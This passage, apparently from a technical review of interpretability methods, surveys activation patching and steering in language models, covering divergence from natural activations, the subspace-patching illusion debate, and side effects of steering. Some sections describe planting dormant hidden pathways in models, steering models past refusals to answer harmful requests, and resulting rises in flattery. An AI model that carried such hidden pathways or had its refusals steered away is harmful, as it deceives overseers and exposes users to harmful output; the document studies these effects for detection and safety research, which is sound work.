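Divergence is harmless for most purposes if the later layers don't depend on the values that diverge. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers in the activation. Adding 3 to the first and subtracting 3 from the second may produce a pair that no prompt would, but the sum stays the same. Adding a vector that the next layer's matrix maps to zero is harmless for the same reason, however long the vector is. Divergence can also be harmless in a number that the later layers do use. If they depend only on whether the number is positive, replacing 5 with 2 doesn't change their output.

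Pernicious divergence triggers computation that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes four numbers, feeds them to three units and adds up the units' outputs. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a total above zero means class A. The third unit's input is the first two numbers minus the last two.

Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference in means is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activations has these effects:

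| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. Someone who saw only the totals would mistake the first edit's success for evidence about how the network recognises class A.

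Moving the first edited activation to the nearest mixture of class A activations makes the edit fail, which confirms the role of unit 3. However, using a mixture of natural activations doesn't guarantee natural behaviour. The nearest mixture here is the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its total is zero, so the network doesn't classify it as class A.

A divergent edit can also look fine in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the edit that works through unit 3, the network outputs A when the context number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. No natural activation produces C unless the number exceeds 1.25. They call this a dormant change, and ruling one out would require testing every possible context.

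When an edited model reaches its output through internal states that natural inputs never produce, this matters less for controlling the model than for explaining it, as with other gaps between edited and counterfactual runs. It matters more for control if those states also cause a dormant change, one that affects the model's behavior only under other conditions.

### The dispute over subspace patching

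*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows the best-known case of pernicious divergence, in which patching along one direction can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction for the feature.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 4 when Mary comes first in the sentence and 0 when John does, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, though any other value would change the model's answer. Patching the whole activation from a Mary-first prompt into a John-first prompt changes (0, 0) to (4, 0), which doesn't change the answer. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (2, 2). The second number is now 2, which no prompt produces, so the answer changes.

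The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one, which can affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch seems to show where the model stores the order of the names.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda ("Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For ...") found this problem in a real model, GPT-2 small. Distributed alignment search (DAS) picked out a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions in many MLP layers, because the matrix that writes an MLP's result to the residual stream reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768 in GPT-2 small, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They consider the residual stream less prone to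 the problem, and used DAS to find a direction there for name order, whose role they confirmed by tracing the mechanism.

One way to detect an illusion is to remove the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores and patch along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the ignored part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a good direction. Their example is a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, but when they remove the part of its direction that the output ignores, the remainder has only 20% of the original effect.

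This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the 20% comes from not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1, as a standard patch does. With rescaling, changing x from 1 to 5 moves the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory in this network also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one here.

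Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from real models. GPT-2 solved the task 91.6% of the time, but the directions found in MLP layers produced the right counterfactual answer in only 0.0 to 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the logit difference fell, which captures even shifts too small to change the answer.

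They do agree that the geometry will be common, but object to calling it an illusion because they see it as a fact about how networks represent things. The two sides later moved closer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), whose abstract attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace patching. Neither side had a set of edits for which the true mechanism was known.

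### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made such a set by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

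Each configuration has 24 planted units in a later layer. A unit switches on only when the activation goes further in some direction than it does on any of the test prompts:

unit output = max(0, **u**·**x** − b)

Here **x** is the input to the later layer's MLP, **u** is the unit's direction and b is slightly above the largest value of **u**·**x** on any test prompt. The units are therefore inactive on every unedited prompt, and the models' answers don't change. An edit that overshoots the natural range can activate the units, which then push the model towards an answer. Liu and Chen ran every edit with the units enabled and again with them disabled. If an edit succeeded only with the units enabled, it was a wrong-mechanism success.

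Some of the units wrote directly to the output, some drove one existing neuron very hard, and some spread their effect over 64 existing neurons. The rest used 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unnatural.

Liu and Chen then tried to identify the wrong-mechanism successes without looking at the labels. They evaluated each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

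The obvious detector measures the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. On the "he" or "she" task, it did worse than chance in every model, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46, so edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. In a smaller artificial network, distance measures set to catch 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

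Their own detector looks at the later layers. They record each later MLP neuron's range over ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, repeat the edited run with every neuron clamped to its range, and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears:

score = (lead in the edited run − lead after clamping) / typical lead on ordinary prompts

For example, the score is 1 if the edit gives "she" a lead of 4 logits, clamping reduces that lead to 1 logit, and the typical lead is 3 logits. The score is zero if clamping doesn't reduce the lead. A third detector moves each later layer's activation towards its 30 nearest natural neighbours before clamping. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two tasks.

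| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Moving towards neighbours, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes directly to the output | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Drives one neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Spread over 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Spread over 128 neurons, all in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The results in the first three rows are less impressive than they look because those pathways push neurons out of their natural range, and clamping removes that effect. For units that write directly to the output, clamping is almost the same operation as the one used to define the labels. Liu and Chen treat these results as an upper bound.

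The last row is the harder test. On the three larger models, clamping alone scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving towards natural neighbours before clamping raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on "is" or "are" in Qwen. But on "he" or "she", the score was still near chance in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

### Training finds the hidden pathways

DAS trains its directions to produce the counterfactual answer, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is the easiest way to do so. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the "he" or "she" task in models with any of the first three kinds of pathway, the planted units supplied most of the lead in 81 to 100% of its successes. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 and 47 to 76% in Qwen. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about the model's ordinary mechanism when such a pathway exists.

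They also tried a version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions along which the natural activations vary most, or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. These restrictions should have left it little ability to change the answers on "he" or "she", but with the first three kinds of pathway it still changed 8 to 26% of them, mostly through the planted units.

### How often unmodified models do this

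Planting pathways tests what a detector can find but doesn't measure how common such pathways are, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models. They calculated the share of successful edits that scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical lead. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen. For mean-difference edits alone, it was at most 0.2%, even though some of them used five times the natural difference.

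Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. When Liu and Chen excluded only the one or four directions of greatest variance, along with the original DAS direction, about 30% of its successes on "is" or "are" scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). On "he" or "she", 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 did. All of these cases came from edits at the final token. Whole-activation patches and mean-difference edits at that token produced no such cases. The neurons involved are active on ordinary prompts, but the edit pushed them out of range.

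These successes may rely on the wrong mechanism, because the original Qwen has no planted pathway to switch off. Clamping can also exaggerate the effect if other components react to it. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, none of the 2,232 successes scored above 1 when the direction of greatest variance was excluded. Restricted DAS probably worked there because the real signal extends beyond a few main directions.

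To see how much the low rates can rule out, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism for the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% for the in-range kind. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways through attention or other tokens.

This is reassuring for adding a difference in means on a short task with two possible answers. It is much weaker evidence about steering the tone of a long reply, where the edit usually covers many tokens and there is no pair of answers from which to compute a lead.

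### No prompt matches a steered activation exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation.

A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. To match a natural activation, a steered one would have to land exactly on one of these points. A steering vector computed from the model's own activations might conceivably do this, so the proof has to rule it out. Mishra and colleagues treat the gap between the steered activation and some other prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. Under the assumptions, that function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They then construct weights for which the gap is not zero, which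 rules out the first case.

The theorem assumes that:

- the MLPs use smooth functions such as GELU or tanh, which equal their own Taylor series around every point (the ReLU function does not);
- training started from random weights and took finitely many steps of gradient descent;
- the steering vector is random, or is a difference in means with at least two prompts in each group;
- the arithmetic is exact, with no rounding of the kind that quantised models use.

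Mishra and colleagues prove that even if someone deliberately chose a vector to produce an exact match at one token, the next token's activation would almost surely fail to match.

None of this shows that the outputs are wrong. Adding a vector one billionth as long as the activation would meet the theorem's conditions but change almost nothing. Because the later layers are continuous functions, an edit that lands close enough to the counterfactual activation gives almost the same output as the counterfactual run. The theorem applies to both accurate and inaccurate edits, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close the edit comes to the counterfactual activation.

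The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. In experiments on three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The natural activations nearest to the steered ones usually belonged to the original prompt, even at high steering strengths.

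That last result suggests that the steering vectors were small compared with the differences between tokens. SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so it can't find the natural counterfactual for many edits, such as the same question with an added instruction to be evil.

In a second experiment with longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With more examples, the model complied more often, as it does under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The same behaviour can evidently come from quite different activations, so steering a model past its refusals doesn't show whether a prompt could do the same.

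### Following the curve instead of a straight line

Steering partway between two values can also produce activations that natural inputs never produce. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this by asking Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

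To steer from Monday to Friday, ordinary steering moves along a straight line:

edited activation = (1 − t)**h**(Monday) + t**h**(Friday)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the edited activation moves from one average to the other. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the halfway point would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day. There are no natural activations there, just as there were none outside the circle, where Grant and colleagues' edit landed. Manifold steering instead moves the activation along the curve, so it passes close to other days on the way.

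The outputs followed the same pattern. Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from each day to its neighbour. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured naturalness by fitting a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and adding up how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between a steered distribution p and an ordinary one q is −log Σ√(p × q), which is zero when they are identical. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering along the first curve and 0.93 when steering along the straight line. Averaged over four tasks, steering along the curve was 2.8 times as natural as steering along the line.

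They also searched backwards for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve. For weekdays, the path they found fitted the activation curve much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42), so the curve is less likely to be an artefact of how they fitted it.

Both kinds of steering end at the average Friday activation, so the curve makes no difference to a complete swap from Monday to Friday, or likewise from Mary to Mike. It matters for partial edits, but these make sense only if the points in between mean something. That is doubtful for weekdays, given the evidence for seven separate spokes. Tone of voice has meaningful degrees, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not test it. Their language-model tasks all used concepts with a known structure, and they measured only the next token.

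### Learning the geometry from outputs

Fitting the curve requires labelled averages in the right order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* by training an encoder, a small network that turns each activation into a shorter code. The encoder is trained to make the distance between two codes match the distance between the model's corresponding output distributions. The method then looks for the shortest path between two activations by this measure. It needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days, but no label for each prompt.

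The table gives the distance from natural outputs in both papers, which use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a paper.

| Task | Wurgaft: straight line | Wurgaft: fitted curve | Oozeer: straight line | Oozeer: fitted curve | Oozeer: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
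| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path was 12 times as natural as the better alternative on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but it did worse on letters and ages. The fitted curve's large advantage over the straight line also disappeared in the second paper.

One likely reason is that the straight line and the fitted curve barely steered the model in Oozeer and colleagues' tests. In the weekday tests, the most probable token was a day at only 4 to 5% of the points along those paths, compared with 100% for the learned path. The straight line and the curve changed only a 64-dimensional part of the activation, while the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers. When Oozeer and colleagues limited their encoders to the same 64 dimensions, the encoders didn't steer the model either. Much of the gain may therefore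 come from replacing more of the activation. Comparing the learned path with a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would help test this.

The results for letters and ages also show why naturalness is a poor measure of fidelity. An edit that does nothing keeps the outputs natural but doesn't bring them closer to the counterfactual run. On ages, the target's probability at the end of the path was 14% with the straight line and 78% with the learned path.

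### Training an edit to stay natural

For edits that already involve training, one remedy is to penalise unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent (CL) loss. To train DAS to change Mary to Mike while keeping John and the order of the names, they would average the natural activations from prompts that really contain Mike, John and that order. Call this average **h**(CL). The loss for an edited activation **h**(edited) is:

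CL loss = ½‖**h**(edited) − **h**(CL)‖² − ½ cosine similarity(**h**(edited), **h**(CL))

They multiply this by a chosen weight and add the result to the ordinary DAS loss. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

They also tried a version that acts only on the dimensions carrying the features and replaces the ordinary loss. In an artificial task with ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also transferred better to classes absent from the training data. Over 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but those runs used three different losses, so other differences between the losses may explain part of the link.

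The CL loss pulls every edit towards an average, which can erase differences between prompts that a counterfactual run would keep. The average may also behave differently from the activations that went into it, as in the three-unit network. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen's penalty instead acts on the later layers, and grows as the MLP activations there move away from those in natural runs with the intended answer. When GPT-2 had to choose between "he" and "she", with the first three kinds of planted pathway, the penalty lowered the success rate of DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%. It also cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%. For anyone who wants to explain the model, that benefit far outweighs the lower success rate. But when restricted DAS could not use the genuine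 directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted units, so the penalty helps only if the search can reach the model's real mechanism. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

### Checks to run on an edit

Of the checks that need little compute, the most informative is to test whether the edit still works when later neurons are kept within their natural ranges. A counterfactual prompt, if one exists, allows a more direct check by comparing the edited run with the counterfactual run. Any later neuron that is active in the edited run but not in the counterfactual run is suspect, and repeating the edit with that neuron held at its counterfactual value shows whether the answer depends on that activity.

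| Check | What a bad result suggests | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance from the edited activation to natural ones | The edit has missed the counterfactual activation | Whether later layers respond to the difference; wrong-mechanism successes can be closer than genuine ones |
| Patch the whole activation from a prompt that differs in one attribute | If only the patch along one direction works, that direction may use a dormant pathway | Real features whose effect backup components hide |
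| Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | The answer depends on neurons outside those ranges | Unnatural combinations of normal values, and pathways through attention or other tokens |
| Move later activations towards natural neighbours, then clamp | The answer depends on an unnatural combination | Some in-range pathways, since results ranged from chance to good |
| Repeat the edit in many different contexts | The edit has caused a dormant change | Any context that nobody tried |

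## Measuring and limiting changes to other behaviour

If an edit turns Mary into Mike and the model later writes "his" instead of "her", the new pronoun isn't a side effect, because the counterfactual run would contain it too. A side effect is a change that the counterfactual run wouldn't show. For anything measurable about the output, the total change splits into two parts:

edited − original = (counterfactual − original) + (edited − counterfactual)

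Suppose replies average 100 words normally, 120 when the prompt asks for a cheerful tone, and 150 when an edit adds cheerfulness. Of the edit's 50 extra words, 20 are expected from a cheerful tone and 30 are a side effect. An edit that added cheerfulness but kept replies at 100 words would make them 20 words too short.

Most of the studies below compare the edited model only with the unedited one, so they measure the total change. Some of the side effects they report may be legitimate consequences of the intended change.

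### Overlap with other features

The simplest cause of unintended changes is overlap between directions. Suppose a later layer measures politeness by taking the dot product of the activation with a direction of length 1. If an edit for cheerfulness has length 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that direction, adding it changes the politeness measurement by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036, so a random edit of the same length would change the measurement by only about 0.14.

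The overlap may come from an error in the estimated direction, for example because the cheerful training examples were also more polite. Or the model may represent cheerful text as more polite, in which case a cheerful prompt would also move the reading by 1.2. Distinguishing these cases requires running the cheerful prompt, because the cosine is the same in both.

### Separating the edit from chance

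In longer texts, a difference between the original and edited versions may be due to chance alone, because random sampling makes even an unedited model's output vary between runs.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, remove this source of variation by giving both models the same random noise. They use a standard way of writing sampling as a contest between tokens:

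next token = the token with the largest value of log p(token) + g(token)

Each g is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −log(−log U), where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing tokens this way picks each one with exactly its probability p, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The g values are now the only source of randomness.

When a text already exists, nobody knows which g values produced it, but the text limits what they could have been. At each position, the token that appears must have had the largest total. The procedure for one position is:

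1. Draw the winning total T from the Gumbel distribution and assign it to the observed token.
2. For every other token, draw a total that is below T, using log p − log(p·e^(−T) − log V), where V is a new random number between 0 and 1.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its total to get its noise.
4. Add the same noise to the edited model's log probabilities and take the token with the largest total.

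The edited model then continues from its own new token, but the noise for later positions still comes from the original model's run on the original text.

Suppose a biography begins "She was born in" and the original model wrote "Paris". The table shows one possible draw of the noise for a model with only three candidate tokens.

| | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, original model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
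| Log probability, original model | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Inferred noise | 1.19 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Total, original model | **0.50** | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Probability, edited model | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Total, edited model | 0.28 | **0.45** | −0.98 |

With this noise, the edited model writes "London". If London had been further behind in the original run, with a total of −0.10, its new total would be 0.05 and the edited model would still write "Paris". Over all the noise that could have produced "Paris" in the original run, the edited model still writes "Paris" 80% of the time.

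Sharing the noise makes a small edit much easier to detect. If the two texts use separate noise, they agree on this token 38% of the time without an edit and 36% with it. With shared noise, the edit lowers agreement from 100% to about 90%.

The exact numbers depend on the choice of noise. Another way to sample is to give each token a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to its probability, and choose the token whose segment contains a random point. With the tokens in the order Paris, London, Rome, London covers 0.5 to 0.8 in the original model and 0.4 to 0.75 in the edited model. If the original token was "London", the edited model keeps it 83% of the time, compared with 99% under Gumbel noise. Both methods sample from the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the models' outputs which one gives the true counterfactual.

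Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of noise would be natural choices. They justify theirs by its simplicity and by analogy with Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory that people choose by comparing options whose perceived values vary randomly. People who generate both texts can fix the noise in advance instead of inferring it, but the result still depends on the kind of noise they use.

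*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* uses the same Gumbel model but changes the text instead of the network, for example to see how a story would have continued if its protagonist were "Captain Maeve". Combining the two kinds of change would give a direct test for side effects in long texts. A researcher could run the original model on the original prompt, the edited model on the same prompt, and the original model on the counterfactual prompt, all with the same noise, and then count only the differences between the last two outputs.

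### Edits and unrelated Wikipedia sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much several interventions change largely unrelated text. For each intervention, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue for up to 25 tokens, and generated the edited model's version with the inferred noise. They then measured the edit distance between the two texts as a fraction of length. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other.

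The interventions included:

- honesty steering, which adds vectors to the attention outputs of Llama 3 8B;
- gender steering in GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, using the map that matches means and covariances, fitted to short biographies of men and women;
- MEMIT, a method that edits a fact in the model's weights, which they used to move the Louvre to Rome and koalas to New Zealand in GPT2-XL.

MEMIT changed the text least, with edit distances of 10 to 15%. Gender steering and honesty steering both changed it more. Only gender steering can be compared with MEMIT on the same model, because both ran on GPT2-XL, while honesty steering ran on Llama.

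Some of the steering changes may be legitimate. Random Wikipedia sentences include biographies of men, in which a correct gender edit should change the pronouns. Unedited models also make up facts about obscure people and moths, which an honest model should do less often. But an edit to the location of the Louvre should not change a sentence about a moth, so the 10 to 15% figure for that edit is clearer evidence of side effects.

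Small changes also compound because each token the model generates depends on the ones before it. If each token has a 2% chance of changing, about 40% of 25-token continuations will contain a change. After the first change, the edited and unedited models are continuing different texts, so their next-token probabilities can't be expected to match. In one pair of outputs from instruction-tuned Llama 3, a weightlifter became a squash player. To separate the edit's direct effect from this drift, one can run both models on the same original text and measure the KL divergence between their predictions at every token.

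Edit distance also ignores meaning. In another pair, a birthday changed from October 28 to October 24, which alters a fact but has an edit distance of one character. A harmless rewording can have a much larger edit distance.

The Louvre edit shows how hard it can be to tell a side effect from a consequence. Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. In one original, Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308, and in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The change of founder could be a consequence of the change of city, because a museum in Rome is much more likely to have been founded by a pope. Prompting the unedited model with a statement that the Louvre is in Rome would show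 whether it mentions popes too.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

Testing an edit on unrelated text can show that it has side effects, but not which behaviours it changes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on 67 behaviours, from empathy and conciseness to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

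They made a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were made for, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models. They tested each vector on 96 prompts, including coding problems, angry customers, creative writing and borderline harmful requests. The variety matters because a side effect such as reduced empathy can appear only in replies that call for empathy.

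For each prompt, they generated four replies at each of five steering strengths. A judge model scored every reply on each behaviour, using a scale of 1 to 4 for all but three, which had yes-or-no questions. They fitted a straight line to the scores against strength, then averaged the slopes over prompts to get each entry in a cross-effect matrix, which has the steered behaviours in its rows and the measured behaviours in its columns. The matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

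Side effects turned out to be normal. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and some were much larger. These are among the strongest in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
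| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code more secure | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Being simple enough for novices | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy copywriting | −0.89 |

These totals cover the range from the strongest push against the behaviour to the strongest push towards it. Only adding the vector would produce roughly half of each total.

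The large effects are reproducible. When Ong and colleagues built the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, at least 99% of each half's 100 largest effects had the same sign in the other half. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. But that test covered only six entries with one random seed, and random vectors are a weaker control than vectors from shuffled labels.

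A single pattern, a trade-off between long, explanatory, proactive answers and terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Steering almost anything therefore also tends to make the model say more or less. Reply length itself explained at most 19% of the effects, and about half of the significant effects hardly changed when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

It's unclear how many of these effects a prompt would also cause. A model told to give minimal answers should give fewer examples, and analogies help novices. In unsteered replies, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance, which suggests that steering ties behaviours together more than ordinary text does. But those replies varied because of differences in prompts and sampling, so the right comparison would add instructions such as "use analogies" to the same 96 prompts and score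 the replies the same way.

The scores also depend on how a judge model applies words like "initiative". A second judge model from another company agreed closely with the first (rank correlation of 0.93 on the replies both scored). Agreement was weaker with one of the researchers, who rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement passed the preset threshold of 0.70 on only four of them.

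### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the vector for another behaviour doesn't reliably predict whether steering will change that behaviour. People often use it this way, for example by assuming that refusals are safe if the steering vector has a low cosine similarity with the refusal vector. Across 26 steering vectors in Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal was between 0.01 and 0.24 in three versions of the test, too low to distinguish from zero with so few vectors. Across all pairs of behaviours, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

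Cosine similarity is symmetric, but side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

This can happen because the vector that adds a behaviour differs from the weights that detect it. Suppose activations have two numbers:

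| Behaviour | Vector that adds it | Weights that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Adding the thoroughness vector raises the uncertainty reading by 0.5, while adding the uncertainty vector lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.5. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so one would expect neither effect from their cosine alone.

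Ong and colleagues therefore represent the steered behaviour by its vector **v** and the affected behaviour by a linear probe **r** at a layer four or five layers later. A matrix W, fitted by regression, estimates how activations change between the two layers. The forecast is:

predicted side effect = **r** · W**v**

Fitting the probes and W required 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model and no steering. To test the forecasts, Ong and colleagues held out each steered behaviour in turn and compared the predicted ranking of its side effects with the measured one. They used only behaviours that the probes could detect well, 37 to 46 per model. The table gives the average rank correlations.

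| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast from **r** · W**v** | Ordinary replies | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied to the real change in activations | Running the edit | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar steered behaviour | A measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
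| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast is clearly better than cosine similarity but still far from the limit. Using the real change in activations instead of W barely improves it, so most of the error probably comes from the probes. This fits the earlier evidence that a probe can detect a feature well without matching the direction the model uses.

The forecast is better at predicting the direction in which a behaviour will change. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most. The list requires a measured matrix, but it is the better choice for finding those effects if the model already has one.

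A forecast can help someone decide what to test first, but it can't replace the test, because even among the largest predicted effects, at least a fifth have the wrong sign.

### Safety behaviours that change together

Side effects matter most when an edit weakens a safeguard. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and checked the results on 17 datasets covering seven areas of safety.

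They summarise unintended changes in a number called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over the datasets outside the target area)

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but it counts an improvement as entanglement. The average can also hide a serious failure. If one of ten datasets falls by 30 points and the other nine don't change, entanglement is 9.5, the same as if all ten had moved by 9.5 points, so people deciding whether to use an edit need the score for each dataset.

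Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, changed the most together with moral and political judgments. The largest fall in a social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case.

Flattery and attempts to keep the user talking consistently increased when the models were steered to answer harmful requests. An instruction to comply with everything might also increase flattery, so part of this increase could be a consequence of the feature. Other effects depended on the model. The same kind of steering made Llama much more willing to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral questions, but had negligible effects on both in Qwen.

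Reducing hallucination shifted political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. It's hard to see why contradicting a source document less often should cause either shift, let alone both, so these are better candidates for true side effects. Because the shifts went in opposite directions, they also show that a test on one model is a poor guide to another.

### Fluency and capability checks miss most of this

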